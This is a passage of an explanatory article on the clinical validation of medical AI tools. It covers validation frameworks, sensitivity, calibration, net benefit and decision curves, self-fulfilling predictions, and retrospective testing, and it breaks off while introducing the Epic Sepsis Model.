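# Clinical validation of medical AI: testing whether a model helps patients, not only whether it is accurate

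## What clinical validation is

Clinical validation is the stage of development in which investigators test whether a medical AI tool helps its intended patients when its intended users work with it. It follows technical evaluation, in which engineers compare a model's outputs with known answers on a fixed dataset and nobody's treatment depends on the result. A model can score very well in technical evaluation and still not improve patients' care.

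A hospital buys a model that flags chest X-rays that look suspicious for lung cancer, and its radiologists see the flag beside the film. The hospital can ask three separate questions about the model. The first is whether the software computes what it should, which includes returning the same score for the same film twice and handling the files that the hospital's machines produce. The second is whether the flag tracks disease among the people who pass through that X-ray department, many of whom have old scars, pacemakers or pneumonia. The third is whether anyone is better off because the hospital used the model. Software can run without a fault and still flag the wrong people, and it can flag the right people without helping them if the radiologists had already spotted every tumour.

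Clinical validity is how well a tool's output corresponds to the patient's real condition in the population the tool is for. Clinical utility is whether using the tool improves decisions, health, safety or the use of resources, compared with not using it. A tool has clinical validity or utility only for an intended use, meaning the stated patients, users, setting and decision.

### The basic measures

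Suppose that 1,000 people have a chest X-ray and that 50 of them have lung cancer. (The figures here are invented.)

Scoring the model requires knowing which 50 patients have cancer. The **reference standard** is the best available determination of the true answer. Biopsies and two years of follow-up might find all 50 cancers, while a panel of radiologists rereading the films might find only 40. If the model correctly flagged the other ten, scoring it against the panel would count them as false alarms. A **label** is the answer attached to a single example, typically 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer. If 2% of the labels in a training set of 100,000 films are wrong, the model learns from 2,000 errors.

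**Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. If a model flags 45 of 50 people with cancer, its sensitivity is 90%. **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. If the model clears 855 of 950 people without cancer, its specificity is also 90%. The other 95 are false alarms, more than twice the number of cancers it finds, so predictive value matters as well.

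Most models produce a score, and the **threshold** is the score above which the tool raises a flag or the clinician acts. If the threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, the same model might flag 48 of the 50 cancers but clear only 760 of the 950 healthy people, for a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 80%. A sensitivity figure means little on its own because anyone can raise it by lowering the threshold.

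**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and an AUROC of 0.95 means that the sick patient has the higher score in 45,125 of them. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5. A hospital uses the tool at one threshold, however, and a high AUROC does not show how well the tool performs there.

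**Calibration** is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the model assigns a 10% risk to 200 people, about 20 of them should have cancer; if only six do, the model overstates the risk more than threefold. AUROC cannot detect this error because it depends only on how the model ranks people, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

All these measures compare a model's outputs with known answers. In *Hidden Signals in Serum Protein Electrophoresis*, Biagioli, Lanzilao and colleagues (2026) discuss what this means for AI that reads a blood test used to find abnormal antibodies. High sensitivity, specificity or AUROC shows that a model recognises a known target, but some of these models also pick up abnormalities too faint for the eye. Biagioli and colleagues want prospective studies of these detections, because greater sensitivity might help patients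 or might only send more people for confirmatory tests.

### Four schemes

Long before AI reached the clinic, Fryback and Thornbury (1991) sorted these questions about medical tests into six levels in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*. Level 1 is the technical quality of the images, and level 2 is diagnostic accuracy, which includes measures such as sensitivity and specificity. Level 3 is whether the information changes the referring doctor's diagnostic thinking, level 4 is whether it changes the plan for managing the patient, and level 5 is whether it changes the patient's outcome. Level 6 is the costs and benefits to society. Fryback and Thornbury argued that success at each lower level is logically necessary, but not sufficient, for success at higher levels.

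In the X-ray example, much of the model's apparent benefit could be lost between levels. Of the 45 cancers the model flags, the radiologists might have seen 38 unaided. They might dismiss three of the other seven flags as scars, which leaves four patients whose diagnosis changes. One of those four might already be due for a CT scan, so three get different care. Whether those three live longer depends on how far the disease has spread and how well treatment works.

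The ladder fits some AI tools awkwardly. Software that only moves suspicious films to the top of a radiologist's queue may help patients by getting them diagnosed sooner, even if it changes no diagnosis. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) adapted the levels to software in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. Level 1 covers reproducibility and error rates, level 2 covers the model's stand-alone accuracy, and level 3 covers radiologists' performance with and without the model.

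Genetic testing produced a coarser division because some predictive tests had reached the market before anyone had properly assessed them. People wrongly classed as at risk went through unnecessary and sometimes harmful treatment. In its 1997 report, which the National Human Genome Research Institute publishes as *Promoting Safe and Effective Genetic Testing in the United States*, the US Task Force on Genetic Testing called for several kinds of evidence before routine use. The gene must have a proven association with the disease. The test must have analytical validity, meaning that the laboratory finds the DNA sequence when it is present and not when it is absent. It must also have clinical validity, meaning that a positive result is associated with the disease itself. Finally, the result must be useful to the person who gets it.

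A test's analytical validity can be much higher than its clinical validity. A laboratory could detect a harmful mutation of the BRCA1 gene without error, yet the Task Force reported that 10 to 15% of women who inherit one in high-risk families never develop breast cancer. The Task Force also concluded that each intended use of a test needs its own validation. Its report describes a blood test in pregnancy that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved as a screen for open neural tube defects. Doctors then learned that a low reading could also be a sign of Down syndrome and quickly began to use the test for that, without formal validation. Its sensitivity and predictive value were lower for the new purpose. The same reasoning applies to an X-ray model that a hospital buys for patients with a cough and then uses on healthy smokers.

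The definition of clinical utility in the National Academies' *Genetic Test Assessment* requires a test to improve outcomes measurably and add value over current management without it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sponsored a longer version of the scheme, ACCE, which adds ethical, legal and social implications and divides the whole into 44 questions. The questions that *Introduction to ACCE* lists under clinical utility are practical, such as whether there is an effective remedy, whether people have general access to it, and what facilities and staff are available.

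The main scheme for software comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) divides clinical evaluation into three parts. "Valid clinical association" is evidence that the kind of output has a real connection with the condition. This connection is well established for nodules and lung cancer, but developers of a new algorithm that combines mood or pollen count with gait and blood pressure to predict a decline in health would have to show it. "Analytical validation" is evidence that the software processes its inputs correctly and repeatably and meets its specification. "Clinical validation" is evidence that using the output achieves the intended purpose in the target population, in the context of care.

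The last scheme, V3, is for wearable sensors and similar devices. In *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) split the technical part in two because a sensor and an algorithm can fail separately. Verification tests the sensor on a bench. For example, engineers put an accelerometer on a shaking table with a known acceleration and compare the readings. Analytical validation uses data from people to test the algorithm that turns the sensor's signal into a measure such as a step count. Clinical validation tests whether the measure acceptably identifies or predicts a patient's state in a defined context of use, generally in groups with and without the condition. Goldsack and colleagues say a product also needs clinical utility, but they leave it outside V3.

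| Question | Fryback and Thornbury | Genetic testing | IMDRF | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this kind of output have a real connection with the disease? | No separate level | Gene–disease association | Valid clinical association | No separate step |
| Does the tool compute what it should? | Level 1 | Analytical validity | Analytical validation | Verification; analytical validation |
| Does the output track disease in the intended patients? | Level 2 | Clinical validity | Clinical validation | Clinical validation |
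| Does using it change decisions or improve health? | Levels 3 to 5 | Clinical utility | Clinical validation, on a broad reading | Clinical utility, outside V3 |
| Is it worth the cost? | Level 6 | Clinical utility (in ACCE) | Not in the definition | Cost, outside V3 |

### Two senses of "clinical validation"

The phrase "clinical validation" means different things in the last two columns. Goldsack and colleagues use it only for showing that the measure tracks the patient's state in the intended population. The Task Force had used it similarly, for establishing clinical sensitivity, specificity and predictive value.

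IMDRF's definition of clinical validation can be read as requiring evidence that patients benefit, or only evidence that the model is accurate. It requires a "clinically meaningful" output, which IMDRF explains as a positive impact on the health of an individual or a population. But the outcomes that count include ones tied to the software's function, such as diagnosis or the prediction of risk. IMDRF's list of example measures starts with sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. The number needed to treat, which is how many patients must receive an intervention for one of them to benefit, comes after these. A manufacturer may also cite existing studies instead of running new ones. So the maker of the X-ray model could complete IMDRF's clinical validation by showing that the model is accurate on films from the target population. IMDRF's slides from a September 2017 meeting in Ottawa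 also support this reading, because they give "clinical performance" as another name for clinical validation.

The FDA adopted the document as guidance but withdrew that guidance in January 2026, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). IMDRF still lists the original as final.

Many researchers mean something more demanding by "clinical validation". Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, call clinical trials the gold standard when discussing the clinical validation of AI devices. They reviewed 56 publications and policy documents and found the terminology inconsistent across jurisdictions. The word "validated" on its own is even looser. According to *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine*,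 people in the pharmaceutical industry may use it to mean compliance with good-practice rules, while others may mean that a product meets its specifications. A hospital manager who reads "clinically validated" in a brochure therefore has good reason to ask what the seller means.

From here on, *clinical validation* means testing both clinical validity and clinical utility under the intended conditions of use. Evidence that a tool is accurate in its intended population counts only as evidence of *clinical validity*.

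Evidence of accuracy is sometimes enough, without direct proof that a test helps patients. The National Academies accept that a new test might not need further evidence if it is at least as good as an old one with established clinical utility, and if later decisions and outcomes are comparable whichever test the doctor uses. A model that finds the same tumours as a second radiologist, in the same patients, might qualify. A model that finds smaller tumours probably would not, because the evidence that treatment helps comes from people with larger ones, and some of the small tumours might never have caused harm.

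Investigators can show clinical utility in two ways. They can compare outcomes directly, with and without the tool, or they can assemble a chain of separate findings showing that the test is accurate, that doctors act on it, and that the action works. The National Academies found that good direct evidence has rarely existed for genetic tests, so reviewers have mostly had to rely on chains. They must grade each link separately. A chain is weaker evidence than a direct comparison because one bad link invalidates it.

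### Why it is a separate stage

Technical evaluation tests only the model, a fixed procedure that turns a film into a score. Clinical validation tests the model together with its users and a care pathway, the series of steps that a patient goes through. With the X-ray tool, a technician takes the film, the model scores it, and a flag appears on a screen if the score passes the hospital's threshold. A radiologist, who may miss the flag or overrule it, writes a report. A family doctor reads the report and orders a CT scan, but the patient may not turn up for it. Any of these steps can change the result even when the model stays the same.

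If a hospital gets no benefit from the tool, the model may be bad, but the cause may equally be a six-week wait for CT scans, or radiologists who stopped looking at the flags after a month of false alarms. Engineers can retrain the model, but that will not shorten the wait. Goldsack and colleagues make a similar point about wearables. A product can do well on every part of V3 and still be useless if its intended users cannot use it properly in the setting where they need it. However, they also write that evaluators typically assess clinical utility through usability and user-experience testing. That is a much weaker requirement than showing better health, because a tool can be pleasant to use without helping anyone.

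Engineers test accuracy by comparing a model's outputs with the right answers, whereas investigators test clinical utility by comparing care that uses the model with the care patients would have had otherwise. A model with 90% sensitivity might be a large improvement in a clinic with no radiologist and no improvement in a specialist chest hospital. Investigators measure process outcomes, which describe steps of care, such as the time to a report, or patient outcomes, such as complications, recovery and death.

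No single kind of study covers all of this. The usual designs run roughly in the following order.

| Design | What investigators do | Question they can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the model on stored records whose answers they know | Does the output agree with the reference standard in past patients, including patients from places or periods that supplied no development data (external validation)? |
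| Field test or silent test | Run the model on live patients where it is meant to work; in a silent test, hide its output from those who treat them | Does the accuracy hold up with today's patients, equipment and incomplete data? |
| Experiment with users | Have people judge cases with and without the tool | Does the tool change their judgements, and for the better? |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which patients, clinicians or hospitals get the tool | Does using the tool improve process outcomes or patient outcomes, compared with not using it? |
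| Observation in use | Follow results after hospitals adopt the tool | Does the benefit last, and do rare harms or a fall in accuracy appear? |

Whether a retrospective test goes beyond technical evaluation depends on the films it uses. If engineers score the model on films held back from their own training set, they are doing only technical evaluation. If the films fairly represent the intended patients, the same method also provides the first evidence of clinical validity. A retrospective test cannot establish clinical utility by itself, because nobody acted on the model's output.

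Most published research falls near the top of the table. Antonissen and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed papers on 173 radiology AI products with CE certification, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. Of the 421 papers in their 2023 update, 57% measured stand-alone accuracy, about 24% reached level 3 or higher on the Fryback and Thornbury ladder, and 16% had a prospective design. Of the products, 31% had at least one paper at level 3 or higher, and 34% had no peer-reviewed papers. The count stops in March 2023. Antonissen and colleagues note that large studies of AI in breast screening appeared soon afterwards, with little of comparable strength in other parts of radiology.

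## The arithmetic that connects accuracy to benefit

Whether a clinic should use a model depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity, but also on how common the disease is, how much harm a false alarm does, and what happens after the model flags a patient.

### Prevalence

Suppose a chest clinic and a screening programme each run the same model on 1,000 patients, and it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both. The disease affects 20% of patients at the clinic and 1% of those in the screening programme.

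| | Chest clinic | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Ill and missed | 20 | 1 |
| Healthy and cleared | 720 | 891 |
| Chance that a flagged patient is ill | 69% | 8% |
| Chance that an unflagged patient is ill | 2.7% | 0.1% |

The **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It is 69% in the chest clinic (180 of 260) and 8% in the screening programme (9 of 108). The model makes errors at the same rates in both settings, but the screening programme has so many healthy people that the tenth who are wrongly flagged outnumber the detected cases by eleven to one.

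The same result is easier to see in odds. A flag from this model multiplies a patient's odds of disease by nine, because the model flags 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. In the chest clinic, a flag raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:4. In the screening programme, it raises them from 1:99 to only 1:11. The model would need a specificity of about 99.6%, at the same sensitivity, for a flag in the screening programme to give the same odds of disease as one in the chest clinic.

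Low prevalence also makes a negative result look more informative than it is. An unflagged person in the screening programme has a 99.9% chance of being healthy, but that chance was already 99% before the test.

### Net benefit

A flag that is right one time in twelve may still be worth having. Eleven needless follow-up tests for each case found could be acceptable if the test is a cheap blood test, but probably not if it is a lung biopsy. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed a way to put correct flags and false alarms on one scale.

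The arithmetic starts from the threshold risk, *t*, which is the lowest risk at which a patient or doctor would act. At exactly that risk, acting and waiting are equally good, so the expected gain from treating an ill person, *t* × gain, equals the expected harm of treating a healthy one, (1 − *t*) × harm. The harm of a false alarm is therefore *t*/(1 − *t*) times the gain from a correct flag. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which means he counts a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy.

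With TP for the number of true positives, FP for the number of false positives and *n* for the number of patients, the formula is:

**Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)**

In the screening programme, TP/n is 0.009 and FP/n is 0.099. At a threshold of 5%, the odds are 1 to 19, so 19 false alarms cancel the benefit of one correct flag. The model's net benefit is 0.009 − 0.099/19, or about +0.0038, which is equivalent to finding 3.8 cases per 1,000 people screened with no false alarms. This is better than acting on nobody, which has a net benefit of zero. It is also better than acting on everybody, which finds all ten cases but produces 990 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.010 − 0.990/19, or about −0.042.

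At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel one correct flag. The model's net benefit becomes 0.009 − 0.099/9, or −0.002, so the programme would do better to switch it off. The model is as accurate as before, and the result differs only because patients and doctors mind a false alarm more.

Acting on a yes-or-no flag is better than acting on nobody only if the threshold *t* is below the actual risk of the people flagged, and better than acting on everybody only if *t* is above the risk of the people cleared. The flag is therefore useful for thresholds between about 0.1% and 8.3% in the screening programme, and between 2.7% and 69% in the chest clinic.

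A model that gives a risk instead of a fixed flag has an advantage, because staff can set the cut-off to match *t*. If they would act only at a risk of 10% or more, they can flag only patients whose predicted risk is at least 10%. A perfectly calibrated model used this way cannot have a negative net benefit, since at least a tenth of the people it flags will be ill.

Clinical considerations, not the data, should determine the threshold for acting on a model's prediction. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. That means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour.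 Van Calster and colleagues warn against the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, because it treats false positives and false negatives as equally important.

The threshold *t* also depends on how effective the treatment is. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of users. For a patient at 10% risk, the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%, so a better drug can make a model useful even if the model stays the same.

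### Decision curves

No single threshold suits every patient, so investigators repeat the calculation across a range of thresholds and plot net benefit against *t*. The plot is a **decision curve**. For a model that outputs risks, they re-sort the patients at each value of *t*, counting anyone at or above it as flagged. They also draw lines for acting on everybody and on nobody. Whichever line is highest at a given *t* is the best strategy for people with that threshold. These are four points on the lines for the screening programme:

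| Threshold | False alarms that cancel one correct flag | Use the model | Act on everybody | Act on nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.0089 | 0.0090 | 0 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.0080 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0038 | −0.042 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | −0.0020 | −0.100 | 0 |

Sometimes a model needs to be compared with acting on everybody. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give the hypothetical case of 100 men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer, 25 of whom have a high-grade tumour. Normal practice is to biopsy them all. A new marker would send only 72 men for biopsy and find 22 of the 25 tumours. At a threshold of 10%, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 0.167 and using the marker 0.164, so sparing 25 men without a high-grade tumour a biopsy is not quite worth missing three tumours. The marker has the higher net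 benefit only above a threshold of about 11%, which cannot be worked out from its sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% alone.

AUROC cannot show any of this because it is calculated without the prevalence or the threshold. The flag has an AUROC of 0.90 in both invented clinics, counting ties as half. But at *t* = 10%, its net benefit is 0.171 in the chest clinic and −0.002 in the screening programme.

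AUROC also misses calibration errors, so a model can score well and still lead to bad decisions. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its predictions by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but following the model would then mean not giving the advanced operation even to a woman at extremely high risk. They say there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful. They still recommend reporting AUROC, together with a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks in each outcome group, and a measure such as net benefit.

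The same problem arises in real comparisons. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (2023) describes two models for prostate cancer, one of which had a higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A urologist could not choose between them from that information alone. In many fields, investigators never draw the decision curve. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, found that decision curve analysis is still uncommon there. In one large comparison that did include it, using a national database, machine learning had a modest advantage over the established risk score.

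### Objections to net benefit

Vickers and colleagues acknowledge in their 2016 paper that *t* is subjective, but argue that investigators need only a range of sensible values. In their example, a urologist reasons that a threshold below 5% makes no sense, because about 5% of all 70-year-olds have high-grade disease and about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. The urologist also reasons that hardly any patient would refuse a biopsy if their risk of high-grade disease were above 20%. If a model beats the alternatives at every threshold from 5% to 20%, people don't have to agree on a single value.

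Decision curves are less useful when the range of reasonable thresholds is wide. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%, which means accepting anywhere from 19 down to 1.5 false positives per true positive. If the best strategy changes within that range, the curve does not identify a single best strategy. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues say one should then usually conclude that the model is unproven, or useful only for people with certain preferences. They also warn against finding the threshold where the curve looks best and telling patients to use it, because patients' preferences should determine the threshold.

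A hospital that has to choose one model for patients with different thresholds may want a single average score. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that net benefit is badly suited to averaging, and offer scores that average a model's losses over only the plausible thresholds. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, trace the problem to the formula, which fixes the value of a true positive at 1 for every *t* even though different thresholds often go with different treatments. Teriparatide, a drug for osteoporosis, has a higher threshold than the cheaper bisphosphonates and works better, so finding a patient who needs it may be worth more. This problem doesn't affect the choice between two models at one threshold, where net benefit and the alternative that Millard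 and colleagues study always rank the two models the same way.

The method also uses the predicted risks without correcting them. Millard and colleagues suggest plotting a second curve that shows the highest net benefit the model could reach with corrected calibration. A large gap between the curves means that the hospital could gain a lot by adjusting the risks, without building a new model.

Net benefit also depends on the prevalence of the disease in the dataset. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* (2025) reports a net benefit for a blood-based sepsis model at thresholds from 10% to 60%. The investigators selected patients with and without sepsis separately, and 33.8% of their sample had it, compared with 5 to 15% in a real emergency department. They acknowledge that this inflates the result. At a threshold of 10%, a hypothetical model with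 90% sensitivity and specificity would have a net benefit of 0.297 at the study's prevalence, but only 0.080 at a prevalence of 10%.

Using a model can have drawbacks that the basic formula leaves out. If a prediction requires an MRI scan, investigators can ask how many scans a doctor would be willing to order to find one cancer if the scan were perfect. If the answer is 30, they subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the net benefit. That is almost nine times the screening programme's gain of 0.0038, so it would more than cancel the gain.

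The most practical objection to the standard net benefit formula is that it counts every correct flag as a benefit, even if the hospital lacks the staff or beds to act on it. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) defines a "realized net benefit" that counts only what a hospital can deliver. In the paper's example, a model recommends patients for intensive care, but only three beds are free, so further correct recommendations add nothing. Converting surgical beds for the patients at highest risk recovers some of the loss, though each false positive then subtracts more from the net benefit. Hospitals can do this calculation before they start using a model.

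### From a correct flag to a healthier patient

A correct flag helps a patient only if it gives the clinician new information, arrives in time, and leads someone to act, and if the treatment then works. The chance that all of this happens is the product of the chances at each step. Net benefit counts every true positive as a gain, whether or not these steps happen.

Suppose a hospital runs an alert for patients who are about to deteriorate, and 100 of its next 1,000 patients will do so. Engineers replace the old model, which has 70% sensitivity, with one that has 90% sensitivity and the same specificity. All the numbers in this example are invented, and each later percentage applies to the patients left after the step above it.

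| Step | Chance | Patients left, old model | Patients left, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags the patient | 70% or 90% | 70 | 90 |
| Staff did not already know | 40% | 28 | 36 |
| The flag comes early enough | 70% | 19.6 | 25.2 |
| Someone acts on it | 60% | 11.8 | 15.1 |
| Treatment prevents the harm | 25% | 2.9 | 3.8 |

The new model correctly flags 20 more patients, but fewer than one additional patient avoids harm. The relative gain is 29%, but a trial would need a great many patients to detect an absolute difference of about one in 1,200. If the hospital had kept the old model and persuaded staff to act on 90% of timely, informative alerts instead of 60%, a total of 4.4 patients would have benefited.

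The steps also affect one another. If the engineers had raised sensitivity only by lowering the threshold, the extra false alarms might have tired the staff, so that they acted on 45% of alerts instead of 60%. About 2.8 patients would then benefit, slightly fewer than with the old model. The additional cases the model catches may also differ from the others. They could be subtle cases that staff would have missed, which would make the alerts more valuable, or mild ones that would have resolved without treatment.

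A false alarm can do harm in fewer steps than a correct alert needs to help a patient. It takes up a nurse's time as soon as the nurse walks to the bed, and it can injure a healthy patient as soon as someone treats them. With a specificity of 90%, the alert would flag 90 of the 900 patients who would not have deteriorated. If staff acted on 60% of those alerts, they would examine or treat 54 people needlessly to help three or four.

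*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) quantifies part of the chain from accuracy to benefit at Stanford Hospital. The model predicted which patients would die within a year, so that doctors could offer them advance care planning, a conversation about the care they would want if they became too ill to decide. For 178 patients, the model's scores agreed well with an experienced nurse's reading of the charts (AUROC 0.86). Jung and colleagues then simulated 5,000 days on the ward and compared the benefit with a best case in which every correct flag led to a completed conversation.

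If staff had time for only one conversation a day, the benefit was just under half of the best case. Early discharge also reduced the benefit, because more than half of the patients stayed three days or less. When a conversation took four days on average to arrange and finish, the benefit fell to 62.5% of the best case. With milder limits combined (10% of patients declining, three conversations a day and two days to finish one), it was 66% of the best case.

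The simulation also shows how a hospital might best spend its money to increase the benefit without a better model. Adding a clinic that completed half of the missed conversations after discharge raised the benefit from about 66% to 76% of the best case. At every level of ward capacity that Jung and colleagues tried, the clinic helped more than adding capacity for one more conversation a day on the ward.

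Jung and colleagues measured benefit as savings in healthcare spending, using figures from an older randomised trial of palliative care. They acknowledge that saving money is not the purpose of these conversations. They also assumed that the conversations would work as they had in that trial. The percentages apply to one ward under those assumptions, and real losses could be larger.

*The potential of real-time analytics to improve care for mechanically ventilated patients* (2020) reports similar projections from an economic model of software that detects when patients on a ventilator make ineffective efforts to breathe. Better sensitivity and specificity had little effect on projected costs, although better sensitivity did improve projected health. The chance that treatment works, how common the problem is and the price of the software all strongly affected projected costs.

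### Accurate models that do harm

In the examples so far, a correct prediction at worst has no effect. But an accurate prediction can also harm the patient if it leads doctors to withhold a treatment that works. The patient then does badly, as predicted, so the model appears to have been right.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, use the example of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the people who benefit most.

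As an example with invented numbers, suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. A model correctly predicts 70% survival for the slow group and 40% for the fast group. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast group would be 20%. The hospital then starts treating only patients with a predicted survival above 50%.

| | Before the model | With the model |
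|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Total survivors | 110 | 90 |
| AUROC for survival | 0.65 | 0.75 |

With twenty more deaths, AUROC rises by 0.10 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart, which makes survivors easier to tell from non-survivors.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is a general pattern in a simple setting. A single yes-or-no feature describes each patient, such as fast or slow growth, and treatment and outcome are yes-or-no as well. Before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat exactly those patients whose prediction is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Suppose also that the treatment improves the chance of a good outcome in both groups, and that neither group's outcome is certain. If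 doctors reserve treatment for patients with a good prognosis, AUROC can then only rise or stay the same. The policy is harmful whenever it takes the treatment away from a group that it was helping.

The condition for harm does not include the model's accuracy on past patients. A hospital could get excellent results testing the model on records from each of ten other hospitals and still lose those 20 patients.

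AUROC can rise or fall when a model helps patients. If the hospital had previously given radiotherapy to nobody, and used the model to start treating the slow-growing group, AUROC would have risen because more people in that group survived. For an example of a fall, suppose 100 people have a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk, with none of them on treatment. Doctors use a model to find the first group and give them a drug that halves their risk. Twenty people avoid a heart attack, but AUROC drops from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer, at 20% and 10%. A manager who watched only AUROC might withdraw the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives hospital readmission as another such case, since a warning may prompt care that keeps the patient at home.

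A calibration check cannot distinguish harm from benefit either. It would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, where the model still predicts 40% survival for the fast group but only 20% now survive. But the heart-attack model is also miscalibrated after helping patients, because it predicts 40% when the true figure is now 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. Perfect calibration throughout is therefore a sign that the model was useless for choosing treatment. If engineers updated the radiotherapy model on the new deaths, it would predict 20% survival, and the harm would no longer show up as an error.

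Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, so their work doesn't establish how often this happens in hospitals. In their simulations, though, harmful cases appeared without extreme treatment effects. Real doctors overrule models, and before they have a model they rarely treat everyone or no one. With more complicated patients and policies, the change in AUROC may not follow the same rules.

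The conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction are fairly common, especially in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule for a scarce machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The rule denies the machine to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. If it excluded stem-cell transplant recipients, their survival might get worse. The technology might meanwhile improve enough to save some of them, but nobody would notice because none of them would receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds that doctors learn less even when the prediction changes no outcome, because when a patient dies after they withdraw treatment, they can't find out whether that patient would have died anyway.

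*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death in hospital among patients with severe brain injury or illness. Its decision curve looked favourable, but in outside data nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived to discharge. If doctors had withdrawn life support from those survivors, most would have died and their predictions would have counted as correct. The investigators say that nobody should use the high-risk threshold to limit treatment, and that the decision curve does not account for this kind of harm.

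Comparing deaths before and after a model's introduction is better than monitoring its accuracy, but other changes in care can distort the comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomises caregivers instead of individual patients. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would show that 70 of every 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survived in both groups, while among patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 of every 100 survived in one group and 20 in the other.

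## Retrospective tests on stored records and written cases

A cluster randomised trial could detect the harm in the radiotherapy example, but it would take many caregivers and patients and a lot of time. Investigators usually start with a retrospective test on stored records, which requires far fewer resources.

### How the test works

Investigators first freeze the model so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the answers. They choose past patients who resemble those the model is intended for, such as every adult admitted to a hospital over two years. For each patient, they reconstruct the record as it stood when the model would have run, and they give the model only that. Then they compare its scores with the reference standard and calculate measures such as sensitivity, AUROC and net benefit. They often repeat the calculation on a thousand random resamples of the same patients to see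 how much chance could have affected the result.

A hospital that sees five cases of a disease a month would need 20 months to collect 100 in a live test, but its archive may already hold several hundred. Testing a model on those stored records puts no patient at risk, and another team can repeat the test on the same records with a revised or competing model.

Retrospective tests are good at rejecting models. If a model cannot rank past patients correctly, it is unlikely to do better on a ward. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospitalisations. The developer had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but it was 0.63 in this external validation (recounted in Yang, Jiao and colleagues, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, 2026). A good score is harder to interpret, because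 a model can get one in ways that will not help patients.

### Timing: the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model adds up weighted items from the patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8.

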